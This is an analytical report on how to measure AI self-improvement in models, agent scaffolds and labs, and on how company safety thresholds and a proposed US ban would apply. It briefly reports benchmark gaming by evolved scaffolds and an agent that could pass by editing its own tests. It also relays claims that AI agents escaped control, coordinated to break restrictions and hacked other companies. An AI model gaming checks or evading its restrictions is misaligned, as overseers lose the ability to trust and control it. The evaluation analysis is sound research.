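A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also reports that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved.

Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

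The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of code written by Claude. If an engineer asks an agent for a change, corrects its first attempt and accepts the second, AI has written the code and a person has steered it, so the change could count towards both percentages. The comparison shows that two labs can both have AI write most of their code and still reach opposite conclusions about whether progress has sped up.

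The difference could have several causes. Anthropic may have had better coding agents or used them more effectively. It may also have been recovering from a slower period, as METR suspects. Each lab used its own index, so different tests may partly explain why the trend was steady at one lab and changed at the other. Google DeepMind also assessed itself, while METR assessed Anthropic from outside.

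Seven weeks after Argon's release, Google had released three more Gemini 4 models. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In the article, the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, so it doesn't require the AI to work alone.

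The situation may have changed since October, but both statements could also have been true at the same time. Suppose a lab's algorithms have been improving by 10% a month, and the pace would now fall to 7% because good ideas are getting harder to find, but AI keeps it at 10%. AI is then responsible for almost a third of the lab's progress, yet a chart of that progress shows no acceleration. A steady trend therefore can't show that AI contributes little. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show that the trend has become steeper, and neither do more frequent releases, since a lab can divide the same improvement among more models.

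### Three days of agent work for each day of human work

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how its researchers work. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it has reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

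OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments than before, and the agents succeed more often at increasingly complex tasks. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents now do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

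Taken literally, this means that OpenAI has four times as much research labour as its staff could supply alone. Its research isn't necessarily four times as fast, because extra experiments need chips and the agents may repeat one another's work. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures do, because research has many possible bottlenecks, but it still thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up the research.

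OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The input measures include the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, and how researchers divide their time. The process measures include research activity and what researchers think of the tools. The output measures include lines of code changed, the number of experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

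Of these measures, only the index of model capabilities measures the finished models. Lines of code and experiments are outputs of the research staff, but they are intermediate steps for the lab as a whole. A team could run twice as many experiments and learn nothing that improves the next model. The index would show the lack of improvement, but not why the extra experiments failed to help.

### Chips, staff and money

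All three labs have given parts of their research to AI, and Anthropic's models now improve faster than before. This is the strongest support so far for treating the lab as what improves itself, because AI seems to help improve the next model and not only help the people who use it. But the labs' chips, staff and income were growing at the same time, and the published figures only partly separate the effects of that growth from AI's contribution.

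The evidence is best for training compute. METR found that this compute did not start growing faster at Anthropic in a way that would explain the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed. If Anthropic increased its training compute at the same rate before and after October 2025, the increase would have helped raise the scores in both periods, and its effect would largely cancel out when METR compared the slopes. A lab with a fixed set of chips would have improved more slowly in both periods. Google DeepMind gave extra compute as part of its own explanation for Argon's unusually good score.

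Computing power for experiments is harder to account for. A lab can move chips to experiments from other work without changing its total computing power, and METR could not verify how Anthropic allocated its chips. If researchers had more chips for experiments, they could have found improvements faster with the same AI.

METR had data on staff numbers, but its published account gives no separate figure for the effect of hiring. The 80% figure leaves a fifth of the acceleration for hiring, new methods and all other causes combined. The researcher who thought hiring was the biggest factor would presumably divide the acceleration quite differently.

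*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This revenue can pay for hiring, so if AI helped make the models that earned it, some of the progress that an assessment of the lab alone would credit to hiring is also feedback from AI.

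## What counts as evidence for each unit?

Testing whether AI is improving itself requires choosing a unit first, because the unit determines what the comparison must hold constant. A test can rule out one explanation for a gain, such as a better model, without ruling out others, such as a better scaffold or staff who have learned to give clearer instructions.

### What to hold fixed

A claim that the model improved means that later weights do better than earlier ones, so both have to run in the same scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line, rather than the scaffold each developer built for its own model.

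The choice of a shared scaffold can still affect how models compare. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, a newer Claude model looked no better than its predecessor until it ran in a better scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) therefore asks for at least two models under at least two scaffolds, with the same task order, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also repeats each combination, so the variation in scores can be divided between the model, the scaffold, their interaction and chance. The shares then depend on how the interaction is counted. If the scaffold accounts for 40% of the variation, the model for 35%, the interaction for 15% and chance for 10%, the "harness share" in *MedicalHarness* would be 55%, because it includes the interaction. A "model share" calculated in the same way would be 50%,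 and the two would add up to 105% because both include the interaction.

A claim about the agent needs the opposite control, with the weights fixed while the scaffold changes. That rules out a better model as the cause, but it leaves two less interesting causes. The new scaffold may use more computing power on each task, or it may exploit quirks of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these by building two extra versions of the agent. One keeps the original scaffold but gets as much computing power as the evolved one, for example by answering ten times and taking a majority vote. The other keeps the evolved scaffold but switches off any shortcuts that work only on that benchmark. The gain then splits into three parts:

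$$\begin{aligned}
\text{extra computing} &= S(\text{original, scaled up}) - S(\text{original}) \\
\text{overfitting} &= S(\text{evolved}) - S(\text{evolved, no shortcuts}) \\
\text{remainder} &= S(\text{evolved, no shortcuts}) - S(\text{original, scaled up})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the original agent scores 40, the original agent with more compute scores 45, the evolved agent scores 70, and the evolved agent without its shortcuts scores 50. Of the 30-point gain, 20 points come from overfitting, 5 from the extra compute, and at most 5 from a generally better scaffold.

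Across 21 cases with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. In the most extreme case, the scaffold for a very small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every practice task in a simulated household. It used hard-coded rules and never called the model.

The gain left after subtracting overfitting and extra computing may still not be general improvement. In two software-repair cases, Ding and colleagues found neither, so they counted the whole gain as possible general improvement, but both evolved scaffolds did worse than the originals on tasks outside the search. In most of the 21 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scaffold for a different model, which makes it hard to identify a "self" that improved. Opus 4.8 wrote scaffolds for itself on three benchmarks. On mathematics, the whole gain came from overfitting;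 on a creativity test, three quarters of it came from extra computing; and on software repair, there was no gain. These figures depend on what the researchers and their AI assistant recognised as a shortcut.

Chance can also produce a reported gain without any real improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the current score. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop keeps about four changes on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, the reported gain averages 2.5 times their standard deviation. On a benchmark where that standard deviation is 3 points, the average reported gain would be about 7.5 points, even though the agent hasn't improved. Testing the final agent on fresh tasks removes this effect.

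A gain that survives all these checks shows that the agent improved, but not that the improver did. Suppose any meta agent could raise one agent's score by 0.1 and another's by 0.8. If an early meta agent works on the first and a later one works on the second, the later one looks much better even though the two are equally skilled. Running the test for effective recursion as a swap test, in which both meta agents start from the same agent, avoids this problem. In a swap test of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

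Few researchers run a swap test on a matched computing budget. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies in which researchers describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, only 4 include such a test. Hyperagents does not meet this standard either, because its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent. That judgment seems harsh, since moving only the meta agent kept nearly the whole gain, though without a matched computing budget.

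The model in an agent also does two jobs, writing changes and using them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates these jobs by keeping the model that does the tasks the same while trying seven models as the writer. Scores with the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, while two of the models doing the tasks were 36 points apart before any changes. A new model may therefore raise an agent's score mostly by being better at the tasks, without writing better changes.

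For the lab, the claim is that progress speeds up because the staff have better models. Testing this requires holding staff numbers, computing power and outside money fixed. The ideal test would run the same lab twice, once with this year's models and once with last year's. That is impossible, so METR estimated AI's share of Anthropic's speedup from interviews and records. A lab could still randomly assign older and newer models to its research teams and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of what extra capability adds to productivity. Such a trial would measure how much a better model speeds up research, but not how much the faster research improves the next model.

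### The same findings under each unit

With these controls in mind, the same result can support one claim and have no bearing on another:

| Finding | Model | Model with its scaffold | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scaffold gain with frozen weights | No improvement | Self-improvement, if the agent wrote the change and the gain survives the controls | No evidence, unless the lab uses the agent for research |
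| A new model in an old scaffold | Improvement, and self-improvement only if the old model helped to make the new one | Improvement from outside | One turn of the loop, if earlier models helped to build the new one |
| A rising share of AI-written code | No evidence | Weak evidence that agents can do more | Evidence that AI takes part, but not that progress is faster |
| A faster benchmark trend | Models are improving faster, if all ran in one scaffold | Agents are improving faster, for whatever reason | Evidence of feedback only if staff, computing power and money don't explain it |

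If a scaffold gain comes with frozen weights, it is evidence that the agent improved, but not the model. Whether it also counts as evidence for the lab depends on who uses the agent. The online shop's tool could double its success rate without helping any lab. If a lab's engineers adopted the same scaffold and got through their experiments faster, the gain would become part of the lab's improvement loop, even though the weights hadn't changed.

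Putting a new model in an old scaffold reverses the conclusions about the model and the agent. This is the comparison needed to support a claim about the model. The agent also gets better, but nothing inside it caused the change, because a lab trained the weights and somebody installed them. For the lab, the new model is the intended product. It is evidence of feedback if earlier models wrote some of the training code or ran some of the experiments, and the more they contributed, the stronger the evidence.

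The share of AI-written code can rise while the weights stay the same, since staff may hand over more work to a model once they trust it. The share is also ambiguous evidence about the lab. If people keep writing the same number of lines, a rise from 80% to 90% means the lab's total code output has doubled. If they write half as many lines, the total hasn't changed.

A faster benchmark trend is the hardest evidence to interpret. If developers improve their scaffolds between releases, the trend describes agents rather than models. For a lab, it may also reflect more chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* why the effect of extra chips is hard to remove. They propose tracking how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given score, but some algorithms help more at larger scales. In one comparison they cite, the transformer, the design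 behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A lab that bought more chips could therefore appear to have found better algorithms when it had only made fuller use of old ones.

### Giving credit to the wrong system

Readers can easily credit an agent with a gain that came from a newly released model. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core code. Running on Anthropic's Opus 5, the agent scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best result reported on that test. It may also select new models for itself, and one copy has run for 161 days.

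Suppose a copy like that scored 60% on its first day and 85% on its last, but switched to a new model in between. Its self-written code shouldn't get credit for all 25 points, because a lab outside the loop made the new weights. Running the first day's code with the new model would show how much the model contributed. If that scored 80%, the agent's own changes to its code would have added only 5 points. The agent would still deserve credit for choosing to switch, but not for the new model's abilities.

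The opposite mistake is to dismiss a lab's loop because no single model edits itself. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to find a faster kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those models never changed, so someone who checked only their weights would miss the improvement. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Mingguang Chen and two colleagues write that in automated research, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one." Frozen weights disprove a claim that a model changed itself, but they aren't evidence for or against feedback from one model to the next.

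### Where researchers have looked

That survey, from July 2026, covers 1,250 papers and sorts them in two ways. One is by what the system improves. The other is by how closed the loop is. A person may review every change, people may only audit the results of an automatic test, or the system may test and apply its changes with no human review. The last column below matches the survey's categories roughly to the three units:

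| What the papers study | Papers | Closest unit |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement during use, including outputs, memory and scaffolds | 393 | Model with its scaffold |
| Training on data or rewards that the model generates | 340 | Model |
| Better evaluators | 318 | Any of the three |
| Automated AI research | 139 | Lab |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | None in particular |

Automated research, the category closest to the whole lab, makes up 11% of the 1,250 papers. Nearly all the papers describe loops in which people still audit the results. Fully closed loops are rare, especially those in which the system also rewrites its own evaluator.

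The exact counts are less meaningful than they seem, because the researchers added 379 papers from a search aimed partly at evaluators, which inflated that category, and one person classified everything with the help of keyword rules. In comparable samples, they report that the leading categories are still two to three times larger than automated research. Cost may be one reason, since a study of how a model revises its answers needs only paid access to the model, while an automated research system may need a lab's computing power. The survey also can't include work that labs do but don't publish. The public evidence is therefore thinnest for the unit with the strongest claim to be improving itself at the frontier.

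### The missing experiment and the missing data

For agents, the most useful next step is the experiment that *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes, which keeps the model fixed and adds abilities to the scaffold one at a time. The agent starts with no tools, then gains the ability to run tests, then to search the code, and finally to write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every version gets the same tasks and runs all the rounds, even after solving a task.

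The researchers would record each round's gain and coverage, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Suppose that adding code search raises the average success rate on 100 bugs from 50% to 60%. If coverage stays at 70%, the agent is solving the same bugs more reliably. If coverage rises to 85%, the scaffold has enabled the same weights to solve new bugs.

Under the paper's hypothesis, coverage will level off for each fixed set of tools, and adding useful tools will raise that level. Only an agent that writes its own tools could raise it during a run. If coverage is the same for all four scaffolds, the hypothesis fails for those scaffolds. The experiment should also give each scaffold the same computing power, because an agent with more tools will probably use more of it.

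For labs, the main obstacle to gathering evidence is secrecy. Cunningham and colleagues name three large gaps in the data: how fast labs' algorithmic efficiency is growing, how labs divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AIs as researchers, and how much models contribute directly, such as the share of technical advances they produce. They also want figures on training compute for models released since 2024, and staff counts that separate researchers from engineers.

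They found no public data on what labs spend running models for their own research. If labs disclosed that number, outsiders could make a second estimate of the feedback, because when a lab spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows roughly how much research effort depends on it. Older estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labour. If running AI researchers took 20% of the research budget, each point would raise research effort by 3% to 6%, well short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half. The older estimates combine studies of different tasks and model generations, so they may be badly out of date.

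Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see which one limits them. That would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though their guesses may be as unreliable as other estimates of AI's benefits.

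Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how that affects progress and human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has already reported some figures of this kind, including staff productivity and AI's role in development. Several of the proposed measures would help with claims about the lab:

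- Software could track how researchers divide their time between doing the work and directing or checking AI. A change in the company's priorities could shift these figures too.
- Labs could report how much computing power goes to running models for their own research and how much to serving customers. Comparing the two would help to distinguish automation from growth of the whole business.
- They could report computing costs as a share of research spending. The share should rise as AI replaces labour, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or training runs get larger.
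- They could report the number of researchers. This might fall as AI takes over, but it could also rise for as long as people remain the bottleneck.

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, so Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to check them, and suggest that governments could receive the most sensitive ones in confidence. They also warn that the level of automation may not track the speed of progress. While people still have to choose research directions, the measures could show heavy automation even though research is only slightly faster. Automating that last step could then make progress much faster while barely changing the measures.

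## Which unit do safety thresholds and proposed laws watch?

Researchers can report separate results for the model, the agent and the lab, but people who write safety rules have less freedom because each rule needs a trigger tied to something specific. A rule that requires a company to reassess its AI whenever it trains a new model won't be triggered when an agent rewrites its own tools. If the rule instead applies when the company's research speeds up, it won't cover a dangerous agent that nobody uses for research.

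### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that commits them to stronger safeguards once their AI reaches certain thresholds. All three have thresholds for AI that does AI research:

| Threshold | What has to happen | Closest unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, accelerated progress | AI greatly speeds up progress, or the company expects it to | Lab |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Model with its scaffold |
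| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Model with its scaffold, or lab |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Lab |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Model with its scaffold |

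OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still current in August 2026. Google DeepMind's come from version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. Version 3.1 replaced it in April 2026.

In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of a doubling in pace.

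A threshold on the lab's pace has the advantage of counting any speedup, whether it comes from better weights, better scaffolds or engineers who have learned to direct a dozen agents. Including expected speedups also lets the company act before the acceleration happens. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, and forecasts were among the things Anthropic removed from METR's report.

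The lab's pace can also overstate or understate AI's contribution. If METR's rough figures are right, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and is moving at 2.0 times with it, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. A threshold set at a doubling would be met if it counted every cause of the speedup, but not if it counted only AI. At a lab where AI only makes up for a shortage of good ideas, the pace would not rise, so a threshold that requires faster progress than before would never apply.

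One half of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold measures the pace of progress, so it can be met only after the speedup is well under way. For example, a generation of models that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four, and the lab would have to keep up that pace for several months. After three months, it would already have built about three new generations. The other half, an agent that outperforms human research scientists, could apply much sooner, because the company can test an agent before using it for research.

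Google DeepMind's two thresholds separate these questions more clearly. Its October finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration in AI research bears on the first, and the report that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes bears on the second. A lab could cross one threshold without crossing the other. Agents that do only part of each team's work might make the whole lab much faster, while agents that could replace a team might not speed up the lab much if it had no spare chips to run them on.

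### What an assessment can miss

Results on tests of ability depend on the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* acknowledges that the companies already test models with strong scaffolds under their frameworks, but it objects to the timing. A new assessment usually follows an event in training, such as the end of a post-training run (the later training that shapes how a model behaves) or a jump in effective compute, so an agent could rewrite its scaffold between assessments without triggering a new one.

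Suppose a lab tests an agent in January and finds that it can't finish a research task that would take a person a week. In February the agent writes and keeps a tool that splits long jobs into parts and checks each part. By March it can finish the task. The weights haven't changed, so the next assessment may not come until the lab trains another model.

The paper distinguishes rewriting the scaffold from two other ways of getting more out of a model. One is to run the model for longer, which makes its search more thorough within the same setup. The other is to train it during use, which changes its weights. An auditor who compares the weights with the originals will notice that training but miss a rewritten scaffold. The distinction can blur, as it did when SIA's scaffold came to include a trained text classifier.

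How much an assessment misses depends on how good the assessor's scaffold was. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on software repair only brought the agent level with OpenHands, which people had designed. An assessor who had used OpenHands would already have seen the level of performance that the evolved agent later reached on that test. The gap between what an assessment finds and what an agent can later do becomes serious when agents build scaffolds that are better than any the assessor has, or good at something the assessor didn't test.

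The paper recommends monitoring whether a scaffold is expanding itself, but says to expect false alarms, since a scaffold can keep growing while each addition helps less. Fully reassessing every change would be impractical. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, and testing each one on 60 tasks, at roughly $350 per agent, would have cost about $28,000, more than the whole run. It would be cheaper to repeat a fixed set of tests every month with the agent's current scaffold, and to add a full assessment when the agent first becomes able to write and keep its own tools. The tests would have to be stored where the agent couldn't edit them, since otherwise it could pass without improving.

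The case for auditing scaffolds is still mostly theoretical because nobody has run the experiment the paper proposes. If better scaffolds only make agents more reliable at tasks they could already do, auditing the model alone misses much less than the paper suggests.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI that outperforms human thinking in most fields or tasks, as well as any AI that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

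The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained using $10^{25}$ or more operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The pause therefore depends on how many operations were used to train the model. That number is easy to check, but like an assessment tied to training, it doesn't reflect improvements to the scaffold. Writing a better scaffold adds no training operations, so an agent built on a model just below the limit could keep improving its own code without becoming "advanced" under the bill.

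*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the early summary that Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill on 3 September, went further and included any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman capabilities. Under that wording, a model could be illegal because of a scaffold that nobody had built yet. The wording would close the gap between assessments, but a developer would have to predict what other people, or the agent itself, could add to the model. The summary also covered systems that match human performance, whereas reports of the bill as introduced describe systems that exceed it.

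The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Using the system only inside the company would count as deployment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

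Two of the traits concern self-improvement, and they apply to different units. One, modifying its own functions, applies to agents. Read literally, it would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, even though they ran on an ordinary commercial model. It wouldn't obviously cover a coding agent that improves a different model's training code, however useful the result was to a lab.

The trait about AI research would cover that agent, but it is hard to decide how much automation or acceleration is enough. AlphaEvolve automated one piece of research and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which may count as automation but is hardly a great acceleration. At Anthropic, the acceleration came from thousands of people and agents working together with several models over more than a year. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular system had the capacity to cause it. A prison sentence under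 this bill could therefore depend on separating the effect of AI from the effect of hiring, which is already hard for METR.

### Would it ban today's AI?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It notes that the sponsors said when introducing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait the bill lists. People could dispute whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the bill puts no such qualifier on "automate." Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill punishes what a system could do rather than harm it has done.

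The criticism of the wording is convincing, at least if "automate" includes automating part of the work. But the sponsors may not see the result as a mistake. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some existing systems would have to change. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. But many models that might help with medicine can also write training code, so a ban based on what a system can do might be hard to confine to AI research.

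The sponsors mainly argue that the companies have already lost control of some of their systems. Sanders's office cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. It says that in one incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break their restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Much of the danger in that case came from agents acting together, which a test of a single model might not have revealed.

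The office also quotes earlier promises by the three companies to stop or delay development if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. The bill would replace these promises with limits that a company couldn't revise. According to Roll Call, Casar said that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is the strongest part of the sponsors' case, since Anthropic both wrote its threshold for accelerated progress and decided when it had reached that threshold.

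Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind quoted by Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti also says that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded similarly to the first announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

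Casar has since proposed something narrower. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later said that a "skinny bill" should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he referred to the original bill, which, according to Reason, uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower law would have to define the term, and a ban on agents that rewrite themselves would be very different from a ban on labs that use AI to build better AI.

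### Approval by a person

In 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a different kind of limit, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule also covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so it can apply to a model that builds its successor as well as to an agent that edits its own code. It doesn't depend on how capable the system is or how fast a lab is moving.

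It is hard to decide what people should have to approve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, researchers approved the run, but nobody approved each of the 80 new agents before the system built and tested it. If approving the whole run is enough, the rule permits a lot of unsupervised change, but if every edit needs approval, it rules out most published self-improving agents. A lab could also comply while AI doubled its pace of research, as long as staff approved every step. Approval also means less when people have more to approve, and human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

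Researchers disagree about whether such fixed limits are a good idea. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on regulatory "red lines", limits that should provoke a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured measures to make labs more transparent. The sample is small and probably not typical, since the interviewers had invited 182 people and recruited some of them for their work on self-improvement.

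Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, a rule that applies only to released products would miss much of the lab's self-improvement loop, because a model can help build its successor without being sold. The bill's ban on internal deployment addresses this directly. Transparency rules could too, if they covered internal models and the computing power labs use to run them.

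Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, proposes separating routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. The focus on configurations is useful because the same model can be used in both routine and risky ones. An engineer might ask it for a training script, read the script and run it, while an agent built on the same model might write changes to its own tools, test them and keep the ones that pass, with nobody reading them. A threshold based on the model's abilities treats the two cases alike. A limit on configurations could restrict only the agent, even though the engineer's work may do more to speed up the lab.
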